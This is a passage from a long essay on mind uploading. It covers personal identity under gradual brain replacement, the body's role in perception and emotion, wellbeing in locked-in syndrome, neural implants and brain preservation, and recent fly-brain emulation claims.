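Hauskeller goes further and says that arguments from small steps are always fallacious. A glass of water cooled by one degree is still water, but it freezes if the cooling continues. That is a good reason not to trust the small steps alone, but physicists can explain why water freezes at a certain temperature, and nobody has found anything comparable that would happen when the fiftieth percent of a brain is replaced. Hauskeller's better objection is to a version from Kurzweil, whose character Jack gets one implant after another and finally has his whole brain scanned into a computer. The earlier steps repaired what was already there, while the last step copies it, so the fact that Jack survived the repairs is no evidence that he would survive the copying.

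### What the body already replaces

People often defend gradual replacement by saying that the body already does it. Cells replace most of the brain's proteins within weeks or months, and nobody thinks this kills us. But not everything in the brain is replaced. Researchers dated human brain cells using carbon-14 from nuclear bomb tests and found that the neurons of the cerebral cortex are about as old as the person. The method works because the DNA in those neurons keeps much of the carbon it had when the cells formed.

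Natural turnover shows that a person doesn't need to keep all the same atoms, but not that she could survive a change from living cells to chips. A neuron replaces its proteins with others of the same kind as part of staying alive, whereas a surgeon who installs a chip replaces the whole neuron with a manufactured device.

Animalists can accept that a person, like any animal, survives with an artificial hip or a pacemaker. According to Weber, the standard biological view also allows an animal to survive the gradual replacement of its brain, as long as the rest of the organism lives on. Olson has argued that an animal needs its brainstem, which controls breathing and other vital functions, but other animalists needn't agree. The person might therefore stop existing when chips replace the brainstem, or only when the body dies.

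Animalism has a strange result. Suppose the replacement circuits sit in a computer that communicates with a woman's living body by radio, and one day her heart stops. The thoughts in the computer might continue without a gap, but an animalist would say that the woman had died and someone else was now thinking them.

### Joining two brains first

Another proposal is to connect the biological brain to its successor while the person is still alive. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has suggested linking one biological hemisphere to an artificial one, much as a bundle of fibres links the two halves of an ordinary brain. If the two came to share one field of vision, one stream of experience might extend across both. Memories could spread to the artificial side over the years, and when the biological side died, the person might lose no more than a patient does when surgeons remove a diseased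 hemisphere. The blog post *Mind uploading and continuity* reports that Max Hodak, who founded a neural prosthetics company, hopes for something similar from links between whole brains.

The link would help with branching, because there would be only one claimant while both halves worked as one mind, and still only one if the biological half then died. But if somebody cut the link while both halves were working, there would be two claimants again. The patient's reports might also provide some evidence about whether the artificial half was conscious, though they would have the same weakness as reports in Schneider's chip test.

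But linking two minds isn't enough to make them one person. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains and seem to share some sensations, but their family and doctors treat them as two girls with different characters. A woman linked to her upload might likewise remain a separate person from it. She might see through its cameras for years and then die, leaving behind a close companion with excellent memories of her. Engineers also couldn't simply load the upload's memories into her. *Mind uploading and continuity* points out that a biological brain has no data port, and that two copies of a mind soon diverge, so a memory from one may not fit the other. For animalists, the link makes no difference to survival, because the animal still dies.

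### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives. Of the 1,017 who answered, 27.5 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, 54.2 percent towards the view that the person dies, and the rest gave other answers.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
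| Uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

In the same survey, 43.7 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, while 19.1 percent favoured a biological view and 14.9 percent thought identity was some further fact beyond body and mind, such as having the same soul. The psychological view is therefore much more popular than the view that people would survive uploading. Some of its supporters probably think survival requires the same brain, and others may doubt that an emulation would be conscious. The teletransporter produces a living human being, which removes most of the doubt about consciousness, and fewer philosophers call it death than call uploading death. This comparison is rough, because all respondents were asked about the teletransporter but only some about uploading.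 Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey.

These figures hardly justify a ban, because philosophers can be wrong and they disagree about why uploading would be death. But they support Schneider's advice not to take a company's word that it can transfer a mind.

### If there is no answer

There may be no fact about whether the person would survive the change. Parfit compared such cases to a club that stops meeting and later starts again under the same name and rules. Someone could know everything that happened and still ask whether it is the same club, but there would be nothing left to find out. Hauskeller thinks this can be true of clubs and ships but never of people, because a person is the same self or isn't, whatever anyone decides to say. Weber suspects that this conviction comes from the way we imagine our own futures. We picture them from the inside and can't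 picture half-having an experience, which explains why indeterminate survival seems impossible but doesn't show that it is.

If it is indeterminate whether a person survives uploading, scientists have no answer to discover, so nobody should delay uploading in the hope that they will find one. It could still be worth waiting for research on whether uploads are conscious. The 0.4 in the earlier calculation also couldn't be the probability that the woman survives, but it could represent how much she cares about the upload's future compared with her own. Two people might reasonably choose different numbers without either being wrong about the facts.

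Courts would still need to decide who owns the person's property. Legislators could treat this as they treat company mergers, by deciding who takes over which rights and debts without settling whether the upload is the same person. If the scan destroys the original and produces a single upload, the upload might inherit the marriage, the mortgage and any prison sentence, since otherwise a criminal could escape punishment by uploading. If the original survives, the original could keep everything unless a different arrangement was made before the scan, because afterwards each of them would have a motive to claim the property. Without such a rule, a rich person could also gain extra votes by making copies.

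Schneider and Mandik want a pluralistic society to make room for both cautious and daring views about survival. Their case is stronger if there is no fact about whether a person survives uploading, because a government would then have no basis for telling a consenting adult that the scan will certainly kill her, or a reluctant one that she will certainly survive it. But this indeterminacy shouldn't excuse anyone who acts without consent. If a man destructively scans his sleeping neighbour, he takes away the only life the neighbour agreed to live, and a court should treat that as a killing even if the upload is happy.

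## What a body contributes to a mind and a life

Even if the woman's upload is conscious and is her, she has left her body behind and may wonder what else she has lost. A body does a lot for a mind. It turns the eyes towards a noise, keeps the brain supplied with sugar, and makes the heart race when a car comes too close. Whether a body must be made of flesh to do these things is a separate question, since a steel leg can also get someone up the stairs.

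### The embodied mind

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued that people don't normally experience their bodies as objects they own and steer. Someone reaching for a cup doesn't have to look for her hand first. In his best-known example, a blind man who is used to his stick no longer notices the handle against his palm and instead feels the kerb at the far end. For practical purposes, the wooden stick has become part of his body.

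*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, brought this idea into cognitive science. They argue that a creature perceives by acting, rather than by receiving a picture of a ready-made world. They discuss a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day. During those hours, one kitten walked around and pulled another in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walkers later saw normally, but the passengers bumped into objects and didn't avoid steep drops. This suggests that sight develops properly only in an animal that controls its own movement. But it gives no reason to think that the legs must be biological, and an upload copied from an adult would already have learned to see.

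The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks the body also matters for feeling. When someone meets a bear, her heart speeds up, her muscles tense and hormones enter her blood. In his view, her feeling of fear is her brain's monitoring of these changes. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010) explains that Damasio thinks the brain keeps a running map of the body's condition, and that a basic sense of self depends on this map. He also proposed an "as-if" loop, in which the brain maps a bodily change without waiting for the body to change. If he is right about the loop, a simulated body could probably supply the signals for the map too.

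None of this explains why monitoring a body feels like anything. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* argues that attention to bodily processes makes no progress on that problem. Damasio's theory is more useful for explaining why fear feels different from joy.

### Clark's contrast

*Pressing the Flesh* (Clark 2008) separates two views that often go by the same name. On one view, the details of the human body are part of what makes human experience what it is, so nothing else could replace them. Alva Noë, for example, holds that to perceive like us, you must have a body like ours. When someone looks at a long horizontal line and then raises her gaze, the line's image bends across the curved back of her eye. Noë and Kevin O'Regan think her practical grasp of such changes is part of seeing a straight line. A creature with a differently shaped eye would have to master different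 changes, so it would see the line differently.

On the other view, something else could fill the body's role. Clark imagines Ada, an accountant who works through long columns of figures by jotting down results and glancing back at them. Clark also imagines Adder, a snakelike creature that lies on a touch screen, where its wriggles produce symbols that it reads by touch. If Adder goes through the same steps as Ada, the two think alike as accountants, despite their different bodies.

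Clark prefers the second view. He doubts that every detail of the eye affects experience, because later processing in the brain could cancel out some of the differences. He makes a partial exception for our sense of space. If a creature climbed, reached and planned perfectly, and was never surprised by the results, it would be hard to believe that it saw the world upside down. But this ties experience to dispositions to act in certain ways, which a paralysed person can still have and a very different body might allow.

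Clark concludes that the body is whatever plays three roles. Willed action starts there, sensing and movement meet there, and it lets people use their surroundings to think, as Ada uses her paper. Such a body could be virtual or scattered across several places.

Clark's list of the body's jobs leaves out keeping oneself alive. That matters little for a task like accountancy but a lot for feeling, which Damasio thinks consists in monitoring the body's condition. On his view, an upload with cameras and hands but nothing like hunger, tiredness or a racing heart might think well and feel very little. Clark could add to his list that the body gives the mind a condition to look after, one that can get better or worse. A simulated body could do this too, unless Seth is right that metabolism itself matters.

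### How much body a vat would need

Philosophers often imagine a brain in a vat, where a computer sends it exactly the signals it used to get from its body and the brain supposedly notices no difference. Cosmelli and Thompson work out what the vat would have to do.

A vat that keeps a brain alive needs a fluid to float the brain and carry away waste, and it needs blood or a substitute. That supply has to rise wherever neurons are working hardest. In a body, the brain also helps control its own fuel by making the adrenal glands release hormones that raise the glucose in the blood. Because the brain's needs depend on what it is doing, the brain and the vat have to regulate each other. The computer that sends signals to the brain also has to change the input to the optic nerves to match every command the brain sends to move the eyes.

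Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that the brain and vat together would have to control both the flow of matter and energy through themselves and their own interactions with the outside world. A vat that made this possible would be a substitute body. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), Thompson and Cosmelli go further and argue that consciousness requires a living body, not just processes in the skull.

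The conclusion about the vat is convincing, but the stronger claim is less so. Critics such as Block would say that the body only keeps the brain going, much as a power station supplies a lamp but only the bulb glows. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that brain and body are so tightly coupled that nothing in the brain can change without many changes outside it, so there may be no purely neural core that produces experience. But things that always change together can still do different jobs. Hospitals can also already replace parts of the coupling. Some patients with failing lungs stay awake for weeks while a machine adds oxygen to their blood.

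The vat argument also doesn't show that the substitute body must be flesh, and Cosmelli and Thompson themselves consider synthetic blood vessels. The argument applies less directly to uploads, because an emulated brain has no cells to feed. The emulation would need to reproduce only the effects that oxygen and hormones have on thought and feeling. If the stronger claim is right, reproducing those effects isn't enough, because simulated lungs don't keep anything alive.

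Experiments on real brains show that keeping cells alive is far from sustaining a mind. In 2019 a Yale group pumped a blood substitute through 32 pig brains, starting four hours after the animals had died in a slaughterhouse. Many cells began using oxygen and glucose again, but the researchers found no organised electrical activity of the kind that accompanies consciousness. They had added drugs that quieten neurons, partly to prevent such activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether a brain alone could regain consciousness.

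### Emotion without the usual signals

If feelings depend on signals from the body, people who receive fewer signals should feel less. In 1966 George Hohmann, a paralysed psychologist, published interviews with 25 men who had spinal cord injuries. Most remembered feeling anger and fear more strongly before their injury. The drop was largest in men with injuries high on the spine, who had lost sensation from more of the body. One said he now felt "a mental kind of anger". But many also said they had become more sentimental.

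Hohmann's study is weak evidence because it relied on men's memories of how they had felt years before, and people may get calmer with age anyway. Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher (1988) compared people with spinal injuries with other wheelchair users and with people without disabilities. Those with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions, and many reported stronger fear than before their injury.

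Spinal injury also leaves many signals in place. The vagus nerve connects the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, hormones travel in the blood, and the face still frowns and blushes. Pure autonomic failure is a better test. In this rare disease, the nerves that adjust heartbeat and blood pressure degenerate, so a fright no longer makes the heart race. Hugo Critchley and colleagues found that patients' emotions were slightly blunted. In 2004 Heims and colleagues reported that a small group of patients performed normally on tests of recognising emotions and making risky choices.

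So signals from the body seem to strengthen emotion, but an adult can lose many of them and still feel a great deal. These patients' brains had decades of ordinary feedback before the disease, and an upload copied from an adult would keep the effects of a similar history. The evidence is therefore more encouraging for such an upload than for a mind that never had a body.

### Life with locked-in syndrome

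People with locked-in syndrome are awake and think clearly but are almost completely paralysed, usually because of a brainstem stroke. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their lives from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 rated their lives at zero or above, which counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18. People who had been locked in for longer, or had recovered some speech, tended to be happier.

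The low response rate makes these figures very uncertain. The share of those invited who were happy could be anywhere from 28 percent, if all 103 people missing from the analysis were unhappy, to 89 percent, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think the result probably overstates happiness, because unhappy people may not have replied and some may have wanted to please the carers who helped them answer. Only 7 percent of respondents wished for euthanasia, but 58 percent didn't want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped.

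Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed members of the same association for six years. They sent questionnaires to 197 people in 2007 and wrote again in 2013 to the 67 who had answered. Thirty people rated their lives both times, and the ratings improved for 11, stayed the same for 10 and got worse for 9. Many of the same people may have taken part in both studies, so this isn't independent confirmation of the earlier result.

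*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a review of 13 studies by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), also finds reasonable wellbeing overall. But in the studies that reported thoughts of suicide or euthanasia, between 27 and 68 percent of patients had them.

These studies show that some people live well with almost no voluntary movement, but not that anyone can live well without a body. People with locked-in syndrome still have hearts, guts and hormones, and most can feel someone holding their hand. In Bruno and colleagues' sample, 70 percent had also recovered some movement in their limbs.

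For someone planning to upload, the evidence about communication may be more important. In Rousseau and colleagues' study, people who relied on a yes-no code rated their lives lower than others did, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for suicidal thoughts. The surveys also can't include anyone who has lost every means of answering, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out. *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* suggests that a lack of interaction may contribute to mental decline in such patients. Being unable to communicate with other people might therefore harm an upload much more than having no legs.

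### Feeling at home in another body

In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each participant's left arm behind a screen and put a rubber one in view. They stroked the real and rubber hands with paintbrushes at the same time for ten minutes. The ten participants tended to feel the touch on the rubber hand and to feel that the hand was theirs. In a second experiment, participants closed their eyes and pointed to their left hand, and they tended to point too far toward the rubber one.

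The illusion can cover a whole body. Mel Slater and colleagues (2010) used virtual reality headsets to show 24 men a scene either from the side or through the eyes of a virtual girl, whose body seemed to replace their own. When a virtual woman later slapped the girl, the men's heartbeats slowed, a common reaction to a threat, and they slowed more in the men who had seen through the girl's eyes. Domna Banakou and colleagues (2013) put 30 adults into a virtual child's body and into an adult body shrunk to the same height. In both bodies, they overestimated the sizes of objects, but by more in the child's.

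These studies suggest that people could learn to feel at home in an artificial body, and that the kind of body would affect how things looked to them. But some of the reports may be due to suggestion, since Peter Lush and colleagues (2020) found that more suggestible people report stronger rubber-hand illusions. The participants also still had their own bodies, and felt the brush through living skin. The illusion lasted minutes, while an upload would have to live in her new body for years.

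### Vulnerability, touch and pain

Bodies also affect what people owe each other. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that some animals have shells that make them almost safe from their own kind. If people became equally hard to hurt, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. The right to bodily integrity forbids a surgeon to operate on a competent patient who has refused, even if the operation would cure her. Vulnerability helps explain this right, and so does the fact that she can't leave her body while someone else uses it.

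An upload would need this kind of protection at least as much, because someone with access to her hardware could pause her, copy her or edit her memories, and she would have no skull to protect her. But a simulated body might need less protection than a biological one. If she could replace it in a second and felt no pain, damaging it would be more like tearing her coat. The right seems to depend on how much someone can harm a person through her body rather than on what the body is made of.

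Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys in the 1950s showed how much touch matters. He separated them from their mothers and gave them a wire figure that provided milk and a cloth-covered one that didn't. They spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, so at least some of the comfort of touch doesn't require flesh. But monkeys who grew up with only cloth mothers behaved very abnormally as adults, because they had needed someone who responded to them. An uploaded mother with a robot body might be able to respond to her child in ways a cloth figure couldn't.

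People also use bodies to recognise pain, and they miss a lot of it when a face can't wince. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 percent of 51 participants reported pain, and most of those said they didn't tell clinical staff about it. Carers and professionals also make the opposite mistake. Yoshiki and colleagues found that they tend to rate patients' psychological wellbeing lower than the patients do. An upload might have an expressive face, but a company that controlled her software could keep it smiling while she suffered. A living face is harder to fake completely, and people know from their own bodies what a wince usually means.

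### Whose body is the standard?

Noë says that perceiving like us takes a body like ours, but human bodies differ enormously. This variation is also a problem for *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*. It argues that to be recognisably human, a machine would have to copy most of the main abilities and limits of a human organism, including hormones, pain, hunger and disease, and live among parents, friends and enemies. But some people are born unable to feel pain, and nobody doubts that they are human. The essay can allow such exceptions because it requires only most of these features, but it then has to explain which ones matter and why.

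Disability scholars have objected to this kind of standard for decades. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that being physically disabled is a way of being different and doesn't by itself make someone worse off, although it can involve real losses and many societies make it much harder than it needs to be. Alison Kafer, in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), criticises people who picture a better future as one without disabled people. Her criticism also applies to supporters of uploading who cite disabled people's lives as ones that anyone would want to escape, even though someone who uses a wheelchair may want a ramp rather than a new body.

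Critics answer that people can get used to bad lives. Practical Ethics argues that a good life also requires things like close relationships, achievement and new experiences, so a satisfied person may still be badly off. Commenters called this circular, because it assumes that such a life is bad and then uses that to dismiss the person's own view. Barnes makes a similar complaint about dismissing what disabled people say. She seems right that outsiders need a better reason than horror to dismiss it, although contentment doesn't prove that someone has lost nothing.

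If uploads said they were happy without biological bodies, biological people would have the same reason to be cautious about pitying them. But nobody doubts that a woman who communicates by blinking is conscious, whereas an upload's report of happiness would convince only people who already thought the upload could feel something.

### An upload and a dish of neurons

A mind might have a body without being made of biological material. An upload living in a detailed virtual town, for example, could get hungry, burn her tongue on soup, and feel her heart pound when she runs. By Clark's definition she has a body, and she may have all the bodily signals that Damasio's theory requires. She probably doesn't meet Cosmelli and Thompson's conditions, though, because nothing in her controls a real flow of matter and energy.

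In 2022, researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and their colleagues described DishBrain, a system in which about 800,000 living human or mouse neurons grew on a chip. Electrodes signaled the ball's position in the video game Pong to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a predictable signal, and when it missed, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. Their rallies grew longer within five minutes of play.

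The researchers described the cells as "embodied" in the game and said they showed sentience, meaning that they responded to sensory input. Other scientists objected to the word because most readers take it to mean feeling. The paddle is a body only in a very limited version of Clark's sense. The cells are alive, but an incubator keeps them warm and technicians feed them, so they don't regulate their own life support either.

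It is hard to believe that the dish is closer to a human life than the upload is, but it would be if human tissue were all that mattered. The upload remembers a childhood and has a favourite soup, while the dish has no past, no friends and probably no experience. A supporter of biological naturalism can still say that the upload feels nothing, and if so, her life contains nothing good for her. But to explain why the dish isn't leading a human life, he has to mention more than living tissue, such as a body, a memory and other people.

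### Which goods need a body

The table assumes that the upload is conscious.

| Good | Does it need a body? | Must the body be biological? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, jokes, friendship by letter | No, though people first learned these things with bodies | No |
| Swimming, dancing, a sense of being somewhere | Yes | No, if an artificial or virtual body is good enough |
| Holding someone | Yes, and both people's bodies have to be able to meet | No |
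| Strong emotion | Probably, or at least signals like those from a body | Unknown |
| Rights against violence and interference | No, only something that others can harm | No |
| Pregnancy, and kinship by birth with other animals | Yes | Yes |

The entry on emotion is the least certain, because every patient in the studies still had a living brain and most of a living body. Pregnancy is the clearest example of something valuable that needs a biological body, since a simulated pregnancy could feel the same but wouldn't produce a biological child. Some people wouldn't miss pregnancy at all, while others would consider it reason enough to stay biological.

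Two people can hold each other only if they both have bodies in the same world, physical or virtual. An uploaded woman with a virtual body couldn't put an arm round her biological husband, however good that body felt to her. She would need a robot body, or he would have to put on a headset and visit her virtual world.

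## What a rule to stay biological would block

A rule that kept every human mind in living tissue would deprive people only of benefits they couldn't get some other way. Today it would deprive them of almost nothing, because nobody can leave their biological brain. But surgeons already replace small parts of the nervous system with electronics, and if that work ever extends to the whole brain, the rule could deprive some people of a great deal.

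### Implants that help a living brain

By 2022 surgeons had fitted about a million cochlear implants. A healthy inner ear has roughly 3,500 hair cells that pass sound to the brain, and the implant does their job with at most about two dozen electrodes. After months of practice, many users can follow a telephone call because their brains learn to interpret the crude signal.

Eye implants are further behind but improving. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported a trial of a two-millimetre-square chip that surgeons slide under the retina of people who have lost central vision to macular degeneration. A camera on glasses sends images to the chip as infrared light. Of the 32 people who took the eye test after a year, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters than before.

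A brain-computer interface usually carries signals the other way, from the brain to a machine. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a 45-year-old man whose motor neuron disease had made his speech almost impossible to understand. When he tried to talk, a computer turned the activity of his neurons into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. It got 97.5 percent right, at about 32 words a minute, perhaps a fifth of normal speed. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials, and it planned to start mass-producing its device that year. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review still describes headlines about mind-reading chips as closer to science fiction than to reality.

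Memory prostheses are much less advanced. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The team recorded how firing in one part of the hippocampus led to firing in the next while a patient successfully memorised pictures, and built a model of that relation. In later tests they used the model to stimulate the second part, and recall improved by about 35 percent. A 2024 study of 14 patients by Brent Roeder and colleagues was less encouraging. It used a fixed pattern of stimulation for each kind of picture, such as animals or tools. Performance changed in about 22 percent of cases, sometimes for the worse.

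These experiments stimulated an existing hippocampus. Nobody has replaced a destroyed hippocampus with a circuit, the case Chalmers imagined. A rule that minds must stay in living tissue would allow every device patients now have, since living neurons still do the remembering and understanding. It might forbid a replacement hippocampus, depending on how much of the mind the rule covers.

### New tissue for old

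The neuroscientist Jean Hébert wants to replace aging brain tissue with young brain tissue. In his 2020 book *Replacing Aging*, he argues that the body accumulates too many kinds of damage for drugs to repair, and that replacing old parts with young ones would be simpler. Doctors already replace failing kidneys. The obstacle is the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which does much of our thinking. A person who received a whole new one would lose everything stored in the old one.

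Hébert proposes replacing the cortex in small pieces, with pauses in between. He points to patients with slow-growing tumours, whose brains sometimes move an ability such as speech out of the threatened area before the tumour destroys it. If a surgeon replaced a small piece of cortex with young tissue, the new neurons might connect to their neighbours and gradually take over some functions. In 2024 Hébert joined ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious medical research, where he runs a programme to repair the neocortex after strokes and injuries.

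Animal experiments suggest that such grafts can join a working brain. Omer Revah and colleagues (2022) transplanted small clumps of human cortical tissue grown from stem cells into newborn rats. Some of the human neurons fired when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team also trained rats to lick a spout for water whenever a light switched the human neurons on, so the graft could influence what the animals did. But newborn brains are still forming their connections, and a graft might join an old person's cortex much less easily.

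A rule about living tissue would allow all of this. Staying in living tissue would remove one of the biggest doubts for the woman deciding whether to upload, because nobody seriously questions whether human neurons can support experience. In the earlier illustrative calculation, replacing her 0.5 chance of consciousness with certainty would raise her chance of success from 0.14 to 0.28. That chance would probably rise further, since many philosophers are more willing to say that a person survives a gradual repair than a scan.

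Hébert's method has a serious limit, though, because the new tissue holds nothing the person has learned. A stroke patient loses nothing when a surgeon replaces dead cortex, but a healthy person of ninety would lose whatever the removed piece held, unless her brain had already stored it elsewhere. Nobody knows whether memories of a wedding, for example, would move to another part of the brain as speech sometimes does.

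A more notorious biological route would keep the whole brain and replace everything below the neck. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an MIT Technology Review article, recounts that the surgeon Robert White moved a monkey's head to another monkey's body in 1970. The animal lived for several hours and could move its eyes and mouth, but not its new body. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero, who hopes to do the same for humans, recently helped cut the spinal cords of three pigs and rejoin the cords with a sealant. His team reported that all three pigs walked again, unsteadily. Grégoire Courtine, a leading researcher on spinal injury, told the magazine to "pay zero attention". Even if the surgery worked and gave someone a young body, their brain would keep ageing.

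### Preserving a brain for later

Someone who will die before any of this is ready could try to have their brain preserved until it is. The start-up Nectome, which Robert McIntyre co-founded, is developing a method that he and Greg Fahy published in 2015. A technician pumps a fixative, glutaraldehyde, through the blood vessels to lock the brain's proteins in place within minutes. The technician then slowly adds antifreeze and cools the brain to about −135°C, so that it turns glassy without forming ice. In 2018 the method won a prize for preserving a pig's whole brain so well that its connections were still traceable under an electron microscope.

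The method kills a living patient, and it works badly if the brain has gone without blood for long. Nectome therefore hoped to offer it to terminally ill people under laws on assisted dying. Nobody knows how to undo the fixative's chemical bonds and bring the tissue back to life. Unless someone invents an almost unimaginable form of molecular repair, the only way to revive a patient would be to scan her brain and run an emulation. A rule to stay biological would let her preserve her brain but forbid the emulation needed to revive her.

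*What are memories made of?* (2025), by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists on whether a preserved brain still contains the person's memories. About 70 percent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. The median respondent gave a probability of around 40 percent that someone could in theory build a working emulation from a preserved brain's structure. Zeleznikow-Johnston's group also surveyed more than 300 American physicians, whose median estimate was about a one in four chance that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information for eventual revival. Neither group had an actual attempt to base its answers on. Physicians know more about dying patients but less about synapses, so it isn't clear whose estimate deserves more weight.

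Suppose the 40 percent is right and the earlier chance of 0.14 applies once an emulation exists. The chance that preservation gives her a good life is then 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.056. If there is only an even chance that anyone revives her, it falls to 0.028. A patient with six months left who values all years equally needed a chance of only 0.00125, so she should accept. The more cautious patient, who gives later years less weight, needed 0.035, so she should refuse to give up her last six months. She could still ask to be preserved immediately after a natural death, which would mean giving up no time, though her brain would probably be in worse condition.

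### From a map of a fly to a copy of one

The neuroscientists' median forecast for the first human emulation was around 2125, with a mouse around 2065 and a roundworm around 2045. Others expect a human emulation much sooner. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, said one was "likely a few decades away". Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks his readers will probably live to see one. He and his colleagues spent thousands of hours on the question for their State of Brain Emulation report, but people who believe in a technology are more likely to devote a year to it.

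The recent optimism owes a lot to research on the fruit fly. In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, a map of all 139,255 neurons and the more than 50 million connections between them. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, the job took hundreds of scientists six years, with help from AI tools and many human checkers. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a running model, in which each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly feed.

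Shiu later joined Eon Systems, which announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the simulation works. When virtual dust settles on the simulated fly, it activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 thousandths of a second, and the neurons that trigger grooming become active. Software then translates the activity of a handful of output neurons into commands such as "groom", "turn" or "walk forward". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

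So the brain model selected from a few behaviours, and the body model produced the movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed criticism, argues that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might have made it walk. Eon concedes that its model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and that the visual activity shown in the video had little influence on the fly's behaviour.

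The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, replied that uploading comes in levels. This is reasonable for engineers, who need words for partial progress. But according to the same criticism, by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, as is any brain model that uses real wiring.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a stricter test of whether a fly has been uploaded. The model's neurons would have to fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a real fly's, and the model should also have the memories of one individual fly. This test matters more for people than for flies, because a model that only walks like a generic human would not help a woman who wants to survive her death.

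### What a wiring map leaves out

The clearest evidence that a wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain comes from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986, but forty years later nobody has an emulation that most specialists accept. Research on crabs also shows the limits of such maps. About thirty neurons control the rhythm of a crab's stomach, and the same circuit can produce quite different rhythms depending on which chemicals wash over it, even though a map of its connections would look identical each time.

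Schons thinks a brain emulation needs at least four things: the wiring, some of the other cells and the hormones that influence neurons, an accurate account of how each neuron responds to its inputs, and rules for how connections change with experience. No existing model has all four, even for a worm.

Researchers can partly fill the gaps by recording a brain's activity before they map it. In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The Allen Institute and its partners in the MICrONS project have now come close to producing both, though a cubic millimetre is only about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos, then killed the mouse, sliced the tissue and traced around half a billion connections. A related team trained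 an AI model on brain recordings from mice watching films. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) reports that the model could predict how neurons would respond to images the mice had never seen.

For humans the difficulty is worse, because nobody can record every neuron in a living person's head. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating one day would take four months. It did not reproduce any particular person's brain, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. They also gave each neuron only 600 connections on average, perhaps a fifth or a tenth of the real number.

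Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick also think people should judge a brain model by how much biological data constrains it, not by how many neurons a computer can run. The Brighter Side of News describes their recent review in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

Stanford University's new project aims to collect more of that data without surgery. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. One machine shows where activity occurs, to about a millimetre, and another shows when, to about a thousandth of a second. An AI model will learn to predict the results. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) suggests that combining the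 two might give a sharper picture than either machine alone, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. This is still a hypothesis. The project had not recruited anyone by November, when Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported that it was awaiting ethical approval.

A rule to stay biological would not block work on the Stanford model, which the press called a digital twin. The model won't be an upload or a step in destructive scanning. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and the scanner measures only their combined effect on blood flow. The project has medical aims, such as working out where to stimulate a diseased brain to make it behave like a healthy one.

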